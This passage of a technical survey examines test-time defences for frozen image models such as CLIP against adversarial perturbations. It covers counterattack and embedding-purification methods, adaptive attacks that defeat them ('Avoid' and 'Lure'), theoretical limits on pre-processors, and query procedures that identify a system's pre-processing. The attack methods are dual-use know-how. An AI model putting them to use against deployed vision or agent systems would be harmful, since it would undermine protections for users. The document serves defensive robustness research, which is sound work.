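Pre-processing itself causes some of the remaining wrong clicks. Ran and Zhao count these errors on screenshots that the model handled correctly without pre-processing, and JPEG compression alone makes OS-Atlas fail on at least 6% of those screenshots.

They also warn that their attacker did not adapt to either transformation, so the results don't establish robustness against an attacker who does. On shop pages, JPEG lost most of its protection once Lin and colleagues adapted their attack to it. An attacker could adapt to the blur more easily, because its gradient can be computed exactly.

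## Correcting CLIP's inputs and embeddings at test time

Several defences built for CLIP use its features to decide how to treat each image, whereas blur and JPEG compression treat every image the same way, without using the model. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its feature vector, or embedding, with the embeddings of a set of text prompts.

Some of these defences change the image before CLIP classifies it. Others change the embedding after CLIP computes it, so they are not strictly input pre-processing, though they also leave CLIP's weights unchanged.

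### TTC's counterattack on the image

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, propose test-time counterattack (TTC), in which the defender adds a second perturbation to the received image x. The perturbation moves the image's embedding as far as possible from its current position:

δ_ttc = the δ within the defender's budget that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

Here f is CLIP's frozen image encoder. If x is adversarial, f(x) is a false position, and moving away from it may bring the embedding back to the right class. On a clean image the same push does harm, so TTC first has to guess whether someone has attacked the image. It adds random noise n and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length:

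τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Xing and colleagues found that weak noise moves the embeddings of PGD-attacked images unusually little. They call this "false stability" and suggest that the attack has trapped the image in a region where small changes make little difference. Stronger noise moves the attacked images disproportionately far. The full procedure is as follows:

1. The defender adds random noise of up to 4 grey levels per pixel value and computes τ.
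2. If τ is at least 0.2, they treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. If τ is lower, they start from the noise and take two PGD steps away from f(x), within a budget of 4/255.
4. They average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, giving the later ones much more weight. With two steps, the weights are about 2%, 12% and 87%.

For example, if an embedding has a length of 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, τ is 0.15 and the defender counterattacks.

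Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets against ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. Average accuracy under attack rose from 2.7% to 39.2%, while average clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise of the same size gave only 3.9% under attack, so most of the gain came from the direction of the counterattack. Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet, from 59.7% to 49.4%.

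At an attack budget of 4/255, TTC's accuracy under attack was 20.6%. The defender took five steps in this test instead of two, which lowered average clean accuracy to 56.0%. Xing and colleagues advise using no more than three steps when the attacker's budget is unknown, as it is for a real defender.

TTC can also run on an adversarially fine-tuned encoder. It raised the robust accuracy of a FARE model from 20.0% to 33.9%, which is still below TTC's result with the original CLIP. Xing and colleagues think adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder less sensitive to small changes in the image, which makes the counterattack less effective.

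### FPT-Noise and later counterattacks

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, keep TTC's objective but use a different test for attacked images. They add weak noise (4/255) and strong noise (32/255) and measure how much further the strong noise moves the embedding:

τ = ( ‖f(x + strong noise) − f(x)‖ − ‖f(x + weak noise) − f(x)‖ ) / ‖f(x)‖

An attacked image barely reacts to weak noise but reacts sharply to strong noise, so its τ is high. When τ exceeds 0.32, the defender applies the full counterattack. An attention layer also sets the strength of the starting noise for each image, based on that image's features.

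The defender runs a second check on images whose τ is below the threshold. Strong attacks tend to shorten the embedding, and a counterattack restores some of its length. If the counterattack lengthens the embedding by more than 12.5%, the defender treats the image as attacked. Otherwise, the defender shrinks the counterattack's perturbation by a factor that depends on how far τ is below the threshold, keeping 37% of it at τ = 0.22. Finally, the defender combines CLIP's answers for flipped and cropped copies of the image.

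On the same 16 datasets at 1/255, FPT-Noise scored 55.1% under PGD and 56.9% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of about 60%. Deng and colleagues measured only 6.9% for TTC under AutoAttack, even though the attacker still knew nothing about the defence. TTC's test for attacked images is probably the weak point, because when Deng and colleagues put it into FPT-Noise, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 10.4%.

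However, the 6.9% figure needs to be replicated, because the same set of results lists identical scores for undefended CLIP and another defence, Hedge Defense, on all 16 datasets, which is probably a mistake.

FPT-Noise also does slightly better under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. This is one of the warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed. Deng and colleagues explain that AutoAttack changes the length of the embedding more than PGD does, which makes it easier to detect. An attacker who knew about the check could try to preserve the length.

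Two methods from 2026 extend this approach. MAC (June) builds its counterattack from several views of the image, and ReACT-CLIP (August) adjusts the counterattack's strength for each image.

### CLIPure's case for purifying the embedding

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, leave the image alone and move its embedding towards a region where embeddings of ordinary images are more likely. They argue that this is easier than purifying pixels. Their argument treats an attack as a random process that turns clean images into adversarial ones, and purification as a process that runs the other way. They define the risk of purification as the KL divergence between the two processes. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is never negative. They then derive a lower bound:

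risk ≥ ½ · average of ‖∇log p(x_adv)‖² · σ²Δt − KL( p_adv ‖ p_clean )

The first term is large if the probability p changes steeply around adversarial examples. Pixel space has many dimensions and is mostly empty of natural images, so Zhang and colleagues expect steeper changes there than among CLIP's embeddings. The second term, which they estimated on 512 ImageNet images, measures how clearly adversarial examples differ from clean ones. The divergence between the two groups was very small under a diffusion model working on pixels and several orders of magnitude larger among CLIP's embeddings.

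The second term in the published formula seems to have the wrong sign. The proof splits the logarithm of a product into two terms, which should be added, but the formula subtracts the second. If the first term were 1 and the second 5, the formula would give a divergence of −4, which is impossible. With a plus sign, a larger difference between clean and adversarial examples would raise the bound on the risk. The bound is also only a lower limit on the risk, so a low value wouldn't guarantee successful purification.

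The measurement may still be useful without the formula, since a purifier that can detect an unusual embedding can roughly estimate which way to move it. But the measurement used adversarial images from attacks on undefended CLIP. An attacker who knows about the purifier can search for a perturbation that produces a wrong embedding without making it unusual.

CLIPure comes in two versions, which estimate the probability differently:

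- **CLIPure-Diff** uses part of the image generator DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that generates CLIP image embeddings.
- **CLIPure-Cos** uses the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the text embedding of a prompt with no class name, "a photo of a."

Both take ten steps towards higher probability and change only the direction of the embedding. When Zhang and colleagues let its length change too, they struggled to get above 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

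### Why CLIPure-Cos's results are hard to explain

Zhang and colleagues tested CLIPure against an attacker who knew about it. They ran AutoAttack's targeted and untargeted gradient attacks for 100 steps, computing gradients through the encoder and every purification step. On ImageNet at 4/255, CLIPure-Cos scored 72.6% under attack and 76.3% on clean images, while undefended CLIP scored zero under attack. On CIFAR10 at 8/255, CLIPure-Cos scored 91.1% under attack.

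These results are surprising because CLIPure-Cos does so little to the embedding. Let u be the image embedding, t the embedding of the prompt without a class name, and c their cosine similarity, with both vectors scaled to length one. The gradient of the similarity gives this update, where η is the step size:

u_new = u + η · (t − c·u)

Every update combines only u and t. After any number of steps, the purified embedding therefore has the form a·u + b·t for some numbers a and b. CLIP ranks each class by the similarity of this vector to the class's own prompt embedding t_class, which gives the same order as

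a · (u·t_class) + b · (t·t_class)

If a is positive, the first part is the rescaled original score. The second part depends on the image only through b, and the class name fixes the rest. CLIPure-Cos therefore adds an offset to each class's score but recovers no information about the image.

Suppose an attack leaves the right class with a similarity of 0.15 and a wrong class with 0.35. With a and b both 1 and offsets of 0.85 for the right class and 0.80 for the wrong one, the totals are 1.00 and 1.15, so the wrong class still scores higher. An offset large enough to reverse this would also cause errors on clean images of the other class. Small offsets are consistent with CLIPure-Cos's clean results, which hardly differ from CLIP's, but they don't explain how accuracy under attack could rise from zero to 72.6%.

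Gradient masking is one possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues give a step size of 30, so if c is 0.2, a single update multiplies u by 1 − 30 × 0.2 = −5. This reverses the image's influence on the ranking, and the next update may reverse it again. These reversals could prevent a gradient attack from making progress, although the software may scale the steps differently from the published formula.

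The small effect of a larger perturbation budget also suggests that the attack was weak. Averaged over 13 datasets, doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered CLIPure-Cos's accuracy by 1.4 points, from 68.8% to 67.4%. CLIPure-Diff's accuracy rose slightly on three of the datasets, though this could be chance with 1,000 images per dataset. Accuracy on CIFAR10 was even higher under BPDA with EOT than under AutoAttack, at 93.5% for CLIPure-Cos.

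A direct test of CLIPure-Cos would avoid the purifier's gradients. The attacker would choose a clean image of another class and use PGD on the encoder alone to make the attacked image's embedding match the clean image's. CLIPure-Cos uses only the embedding, so if the two embeddings matched exactly, it would have to assign both images the same class.

### ATAC and the leaked label

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, object that TTC moves the embedding away from its false position without aiming at the right one. Their own defence gets a direction from altered copies of the image. Flips and rotations disturb an adversarial perturbation more than they disturb the content, so the embeddings of the copies should lie a little closer to the truth. ATAC works in three steps:

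1. The defender makes five copies, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and computes their embeddings.
2. They compute the shift from the original embedding to each copy and average the five shifts. They also measure how closely the shifts agree in direction, using cosine similarity.
3. If the agreement is above 0.85, they treat the image as attacked and move its embedding by seven times the average shift. Otherwise they leave it alone.

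The published formulas have the opposite sign, so they would move the embedding away from the copies, which contradicts Su and Balogh's explanation of the method.

Moving the embedding past the average of the copies can correct an error that averaging alone would leave. Suppose an attacked image has a similarity of 0.2 to the right class and 0.9 to a wrong one, and the copies average 0.3 and 0.85. Each copy may still give the wrong answer, and so does their average. Multiplying the shift from the attacked image to that average by seven adds 0.7 to the first score and subtracts 0.35 from the second. The right class then scores higher, with 0.9 against 0.55 before rescaling.

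On 13 datasets at 4/255, ATAC scored 80.9% under PGD but only 60.2% on clean images. A defence shouldn't make attacked images easier to classify than clean ones. Su and Balogh explain that untargeted PGD uses the correct label to push the embedding away from the correct class, and ATAC finds that class by reversing the push.

They tested this explanation on six datasets by varying how much the attack depends on the correct label. ATAC's clean accuracy averaged about 58% on these datasets.

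| Attack, not adapted to ATAC | ATAC's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, 4/255 | 81.4 |
| Untargeted PGD, 127.5/255 | 88.7 |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong answer | 54.1 |
| PGD on the features, without a label | 37.5 |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4 |

In the second row, the larger budget gave ATAC a clearer direction to reverse, though such a result would normally indicate a broken attack. The last row is a better estimate of ATAC's accuracy against an attacker who wants a particular result, but it still assumes that the attacker doesn't know about ATAC.

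FPT-Noise may benefit from the same leak. On STL10, a set of everyday objects, it scored 95.6% under AutoAttack and 95.4% on clean images.

### Adaptive attacks on ATAC and TTC

Both defences use a threshold to decide whether to act, and a hard threshold has no useful gradient. Su and Balogh replaced it with a steep sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, so that PGD could follow the gradient through the whole defence. They then tried two strategies against ATAC:

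- **Avoid** raises the classification loss of the uncorrected embedding and makes the copies' shifts disagree, so that ATAC leaves the image alone.
- **Lure** makes the shifts agree, so that ATAC acts, and raises the loss of the corrected embedding. The defence then moves the embedding to a wrong answer.

They built the same two attacks for TTC. The Avoid attack makes the image sensitive to noise, so TTC treats it as clean. The Lure attack makes the image look falsely stable and raises the loss after the counterattack.

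ATAC's average accuracy over six datasets fell from 79.7% under ordinary PGD to 24.6% under Avoid and 7.7% under Lure, while TTC's fell from 16.5% to 2.4% and 1.1%. (These averages are calculated from the results for each dataset and differ slightly from the ones Su and Balogh print, which include 7.2% for ATAC under Lure.) Lure probably works better against ATAC because raising the loss tends to make the shifts agree, whereas Avoid has to raise the loss while making them disagree.

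Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining accuracy "nontrivial" and count the computation the attack requires as a further advantage. But the attack takes about 0.65 seconds per image, which will deter few attackers. It also ran for only ten steps, so a longer attack might lower accuracy further.

The table also includes results for FPT-Noise and CLIPure. TTC, FPT-Noise and ATAC used a small version of CLIP (ViT-B/32), and CLIPure used a larger one (ViT-L/14). The datasets also differ, so the best comparisons are between rows for the same defence. The last column gives the number of passes through the image encoder, beyond the one CLIP always needs, for images the defence treats as attacked.

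| Defence | Datasets | Attack and budget | Attacker knew of the defence | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Extra passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16 | PGD, 1/255 | No | 59.8 | 39.2 | 3 forward, 2 backward |
| TTC | 16 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | No | 59.8 | 6.9 | 3 forward, 2 backward |
| FPT-Noise | 16 | PGD, 1/255 | No | 60.4 | 55.1 | 5 forward, 2 backward, plus flips and crops |
| FPT-Noise | 16 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | No | 60.5 | 56.9 | 5 forward, 2 backward, plus flips and crops |
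| TTC | 6 | PGD, 4/255 | No | 54.7 | 16.5 | 6 forward, 5 backward |
| TTC | 6 | Lure, 4/255 | Yes | 54.7 | 1.1 | 6 forward, 5 backward |
| ATAC | 6 | PGD, 4/255 | No | 57.3 | 79.7 | 5 forward |
| ATAC | 6 | Lure, 4/255 | Yes | 57.3 | 7.7 | 5 forward |
| CLIPure-Diff | 13 | AutoAttack's gradient attacks, 4/255 | Yes | 70.8 | 63.3 | None, but ten steps with a diffusion model |
| CLIPure-Cos | 13 | AutoAttack's gradient attacks, 4/255 | Yes | 73.2 | 67.4 | None |

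All of these defences are faster than pixel-level diffusion. In Su and Balogh's timings, processing 1,000 images took 3.6 seconds with CLIP alone, 18.4 with ATAC and 20.7 with TTC. Zhang and colleagues report that CLIPure-Cos adds 14% to CLIP's running time. CLIPure-Diff takes 28 times as long as CLIP, and DiffPure about 6,000 times as long.

These defences also need different kinds of access. TTC and FPT-Noise compute gradients through the image encoder, so the user must have its weights. ATAC and CLIPure-Cos need only embeddings, so a customer could use them with a paid service that returns embeddings for images and, for CLIPure-Cos, text. CLIPure-Cos can't protect a backbone without a text encoder, such as DINOv2. TTC and ATAC could in principle run on DINOv2's features, but the user would have to reset their thresholds, which come from tests on CLIP.

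## Limits that hold for any pre-processor

Most of the defences above lost much of their measured accuracy once someone attacked the whole pipeline. Some causes are specific to one design, such as a hard threshold or a missing gradient. Others apply to any pre-processor placed in front of a frozen model.

### A pre-processor and a model form one classifier

A pre-processor g followed by a frozen classifier f is itself a classifier, h(x) = f(g(x)), so any requirement for a classifier to be robust also applies to h. If h is robust and f is not, the robustness comes from g.

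Conversely, a robust classifier can be turned into a robust pre-processor. The pre-processor runs the classifier on the image and passes the frozen model a stored photograph of the predicted class. The frozen model labels that photograph correctly, so the pair is exactly as robust as the classifier. For classification, finding a robust pre-processor is therefore the same problem as finding a robust classifier. Finding a robust pre-processor is harder for a backbone with many uses, because a stored photograph would be useless for estimating depth or reading text.

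Robust classifiers seem to need a lot of data. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) cites a proof that, on a simple synthetic task, robustness takes more training examples than ordinary accuracy, regardless of computing power. On CIFAR10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images but far less on new ones, so the model has enough capacity but too few examples. The results for pre-processors fit this. The RTFE reached about the same robust accuracy as an adversarially trained ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset, and CRoPD lost most of its protection when trained on less data.

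But the argument doesn't require the defender to collect the data. A public diffusion model already contains information from its training images, and research that Tramèr cites found that unlabelled images improve robustness too. Robustness is still possible under the argument, which suggests that a pre-processor will end up about as robust as the best adversarially trained classifiers with similar data, and that a much higher claim deserves suspicion.

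Resizing also shows why the pre-processor and the model need to be considered together. An attacker can exploit the way software shrinks an image, and several defences protect only the shrinking step. The query attack in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* targets the scaling, its defence and the model together, and it made most of these defences ineffective.

### Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification

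Some defences, like MagNet, can also reject an image. Tramèr proves that this task is closely related to classifying the image correctly, although it looks easier. He defines a detector as a classifier that can either label an image or reject it. The detector is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε.

Such a detector can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε/2. The classifier receives an image x̂, which may be altered, and works as follows:

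1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker changed x to x̂, moving it by at most ε/2. The search will find at least one accepted image, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x̂. Every image in the search lies within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so any label the search finds is correct. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

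A second theorem gives the converse, a way to build a detector from a classifier that is robust within ε/2. The detector rejects an input x̂ if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of it a different label. It cannot accept a wrongly labelled image at distance ε from a clean image x, because the point halfway between them would need both the wrong label and the right one. However, the detector also rejects clean images near a class boundary, so its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

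The reduction gives a quick check on published claims. One CIFAR10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against l2 changes of up to 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier scored 30%. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

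The weak point is the amount of computation the search needs. On a CIFAR10 image with ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine whole-number levels, so the number of candidates has more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search would be faster but could miss the accepted images. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast robust detector without a fast robust classifier. Tramèr thinks this unlikely because data seems to limit robustness more than computation does, but he presents this as evidence, not proof.

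### What carries over to purification

A purifier that never rejects an image doesn't need the reduction. The purifier and the frozen model together already label every input, so their claimed robustness can be compared directly with that of robust classifiers at the full budget ε. They also need no search, so the running time is just that of the purifier plus that of the model. If the system can also reject images, as MagNet can, the reduction applies to the system as a whole.

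Neither argument settles whether a very slow purifier could be more robust than a fast one. Denoised smoothing uses thousands of model runs to obtain its certified radii, and Tramèr considers it highly plausible that extra computation can improve certificates. But he knows of no way to use the extra computation to make the classifier itself more robust.

His proofs also require a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial sticker, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, violates that inequality, so the reduction doesn't apply to stickers. The composition argument still applies to them because it doesn't depend on how the attacker measures the change.

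### How a small residue flips a sensitive model

A denoiser can remove most of a perturbation and still fail, because what remains passes through a model that may be extremely sensitive to it. The two sensitivities multiply:

change in score ≤ S_f · S_g · size of the attacker's change

Here S_g is the largest factor by which the pre-processor can scale a change, and S_f is the largest change in the model's score per unit of change in its input.

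A linear classifier on a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 weights. If each weight has an absolute value of 0.01, S_f is about 1,505, and an attack at 8/255, or 0.031, can move the score by 47. A denoiser that shrinks every change to a tenth leaves an invisible perturbation of less than one grey level per value. That perturbation can still move the score by 4.7, which is enough to change the answer if the correct class leads by 3. To prevent this, the denoiser would have to remove about 94% of the original perturbation.

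The pattern of the residue matters as much as its size. The score moves by 4.7 only if the residue has the same signs as the attack. If the denoiser randomizes the signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. This helps explain why a denoiser can do so well against an attacker who ignores it. An adaptive attacker searches for changes whose residue still aligns with the model's weights.

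Real systems have the same difficulty. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's answer by changing each pixel value by about one grey level, so a purifier that shrank an 8/255 attack eightfold might still leave enough to change the answer. Liu and Wei's diffusion purifier shrank random changes only about fourfold. S_g can also exceed 1, as it did for the denoisers that enlarged the perturbation.

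However, the product is only an upper limit. The pair is safer than this limit implies if the pre-processor passes on only changes that the model ignores, as HGD is trained to do. A user can also lower S_f by choosing a hardened backbone.

### Detail that the attack and the task share

The frozen model can't recover information that the pre-processor has removed. In some cases the attacker can destroy the information before the pre-processor runs. Suppose two screenshots differ in one digit, printed 10 grey levels darker than the background. An attacker can move each differing pixel by 5 levels and turn both screenshots into the same image. No pre-processor or model could then tell which screenshot the image came from.

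If two images have different correct answers and lie within twice the attacker's budget of each other, no system can be robust on both. Some published claims violate this limit. Tramèr points out that one detector for handwritten digits was claimed to withstand l2 changes of 8.9, much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

Photographs of different objects differ by much more than the attack budgets used in most experiments. People can still recognise the attacked images, so the necessary information is still there. Most of the loss in clean accuracy from pre-processing, such as PaliGemma's under blur, is therefore avoidable in principle. Blur reduces accuracy because it removes all fine detail, whether it came from the attacker or the scene. A pre-processor that could separate the two would have to represent a good deal about what the image shows,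 which makes the learning problem even harder.

More aggressive cleaning doesn't always give more protection. When Lin and colleagues extended the mask of their four-step purifier to the whole shop page, clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.5%. Accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defence also fell, from 87.5% to 80.8%, but with 60 attacked pages this drop could be due to chance.

### Nine test-time defences, measured again

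Räber and colleagues write that purification should work independently of any robustness in the classifier. If so, adding a purifier to an already hardened model should make it more robust. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, a study of nine defences that run an iterative computation on each new image. Seven change the input, while SODEF and closed-loop control change the model's internal features.

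All results are for CIFAR10 at 8/255, except those for closed-loop control, which are at 2/255. Running time is relative to the model without the defence.

| Defence | What it does to each image | Running time | Accuracy in earlier tests (%) | Accuracy re-measured (%) | Model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Stabilises the features with a differential equation | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
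| Hedge Defense | Perturbs the image to raise the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary | Raises the model's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| AID-purifier | Makes the image look clean to an attack detector | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Natural supervision | Lowers a contrastive loss | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| SOAP | Makes altered copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
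| ATLD+ | Makes the image look clean to a discriminator | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the features layer by layer | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| ADP | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The first five defences used a model that was already robust. None of them improved it, and four made it slightly worse.

The other four are closer to what a user with an ordinary frozen backbone faces. Three of them raised accuracy under attack by at most six points. The fourth, ADP, a forerunner of diffusion purification, raised it from zero to 33.7%, so the study doesn't rule out some benefit from purification. But the attack on ADP used only ten steps, and a longer one might lower the figure. Croce and colleagues also found an apparent gain for AID-purifier on photographs of house numbers, from 10.5% to 29.1% at 12/255. A longer attack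 cut this to 25.0%, while standard adversarial training reaches more than 40%.

The earlier tests went wrong in different ways:

- **The attack submitted clean images.** By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't fool the model. SODEF's developers ran it on a robust model and tested their defence on the output, so more than half of the "attacked" images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues kept the failed perturbations instead, and accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.
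- **The gradient was too crude.** As with diffusion purifiers, the identity was a poor substitute. Against SOAP, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images. ADP's developers had also used the identity, although they could have computed the real gradient.
- **The defence only hid the gradient.** Anti-adversary makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts, so it can't correct a wrong answer. An attack that used only the predicted labels worked equally well with and without it.

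AutoAttack also stops improving a perturbation once the undefended model gives a wrong answer, so its images may transfer poorly to a defended system. This could partly explain why FPT-Noise scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

The same kind of mistake has since appeared in the evaluation of a newer defence, CLIPure. *TARO* (2026) re-examines its CIFAR10 results, which came from a test that accidentally cut off the gradient through the purification steps. With the gradient restored, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 91.1% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Cos and from 88.0% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Diff. This supports the suspicion of gradient masking and shows that the comparison with robust classifiers is a useful warning. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier and argues that such defences can still work if their developers test them with full gradients.

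A correct gradient isn't enough to make results comparable. Du and colleagues note that a purifier's score can also depend on the evaluator's choice of how many purified copies to use, how many adversarial candidates to generate for each image, and whether to keep the last candidate or the one with the highest loss.

### Attackers who can only send queries

The arguments so far concern attackers who know the whole system. A pre-processor does more against someone who sees only the final label and doesn't know that the pre-processor is there. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much larger such an attacker's changes have to be. The table gives the average l2 size of the change needed to fool an ImageNet classifier with the HopSkipJump attack:

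| Pre-processor | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels (nearest pixel) | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural compression (hyperprior, level 8) | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| SwinIR, a learned denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

An attacker who is unaware of the pre-processor wastes effort on changes that it discards. This form of resizing keeps only about one pixel in 21, so an attacker who changes every pixel needs a perturbation whose l2 norm is about √21, or 4.6, times as large, which almost exactly matches the measured increase. Extra queries don't help, because the attacks stopped improving after about 10,000.

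An attacker who knows about the resizing can shrink the image first and attack the small version, which the resizing step leaves unchanged. They then compute the full-size image closest to the original that shrinks to the result. Rounding and JPEG compression need a different method, in which the attacker applies the pre-processor to each query so that the changes being tested survive it.

Simple pre-processors lose their advantage when the attacker knows about them. JPEG and rounding even made the system easier to fool than the classifier alone, probably because a tiny change can push a value across a rounding threshold. The learned denoiser, SwinIR, still forced the attacker to make changes almost three times as large. On a 224 by 224 image, the typical change per value would be about 2 grey levels with no pre-processor, 7 for an attacker who knows about SwinIR and 16 for one who doesn't.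 Chains of ordinary steps also helped. Against a different attack, aimed at a chosen class, resizing, cropping and JPEG together raised the distance from 19.1 to 153.7 when the attacker knew about them and to 283.1 when the attacker didn't.

The attacker can often find out which pre-processor a system uses:

1. They search for two nearly identical images that get different labels. The images differ in one pixel, by one grey level, so almost any further change is likely to alter a label. This takes about 40 queries.
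2. They guess a pre-processor, such as "the system crops the outer 16 pixels".
3. They change both images in a way that would make no difference if the guess were right, here by altering only the border.
4. If either label changes, the guess is wrong. If both stay the same over repeated trials, it is probably right.

Sitawarin and colleagues used queries to identify the pre-processing in models hosted by Hugging Face. On average it took 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG setting and 49 for a common type of resizing. An unusual resizing took 632. The attacker only has to identify the pre-processing once and can then attack any number of images.

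Sitawarin and colleagues' method for identifying a pre-processor works only if the right one is on the attacker's list of guesses. A privately trained denoiser would be harder to identify, and they did not try to identify one. But the attacker may not need to know the exact denoiser. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of their transferred attacks on diffusion purifiers to a sensitivity that all such purifiers share, though their attacker had the classifier's weights.

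### Secret keys

A defender can also make the pre-processor depend on a secret key, in keeping with Kerckhoffs' principle. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues developed such a defence for Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Gmail uses a neural network, Magika, to identify an attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, and its weights were public. An attacker could disguise the type of 90% of files by changing 13 bytes in each, without breaking them.

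The defence encrypts these bytes before the network reads them, using a standard cipher, AES, weakened to a single round of scrambling instead of the usual several. More rounds made the network much less accurate, because a tiny change in the file then alters the encrypted bytes too much. Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew the method but not the key, and trained 512 substitute models with other keys. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

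This result doesn't apply to a frozen model, because the defender trains a new Magika for each key. A network trained on ordinary files or photographs could not interpret encrypted ones. The study also tested the defence mainly against transferred attacks. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the key and the weights, or who can send enough queries, could still succeed.

With a frozen image model, the defender could use a secret key only to choose among pre-processors whose output still looks like a photograph, which makes the key much less useful. In the same study, milder secrets of this kind did not stop a determined attacker. When the defender hid which parts of the file the network read, attackers who trained many substitute models raised their success rate above 90%. MagNet, which chose randomly among private auto-encoders, had failed in a similar way.
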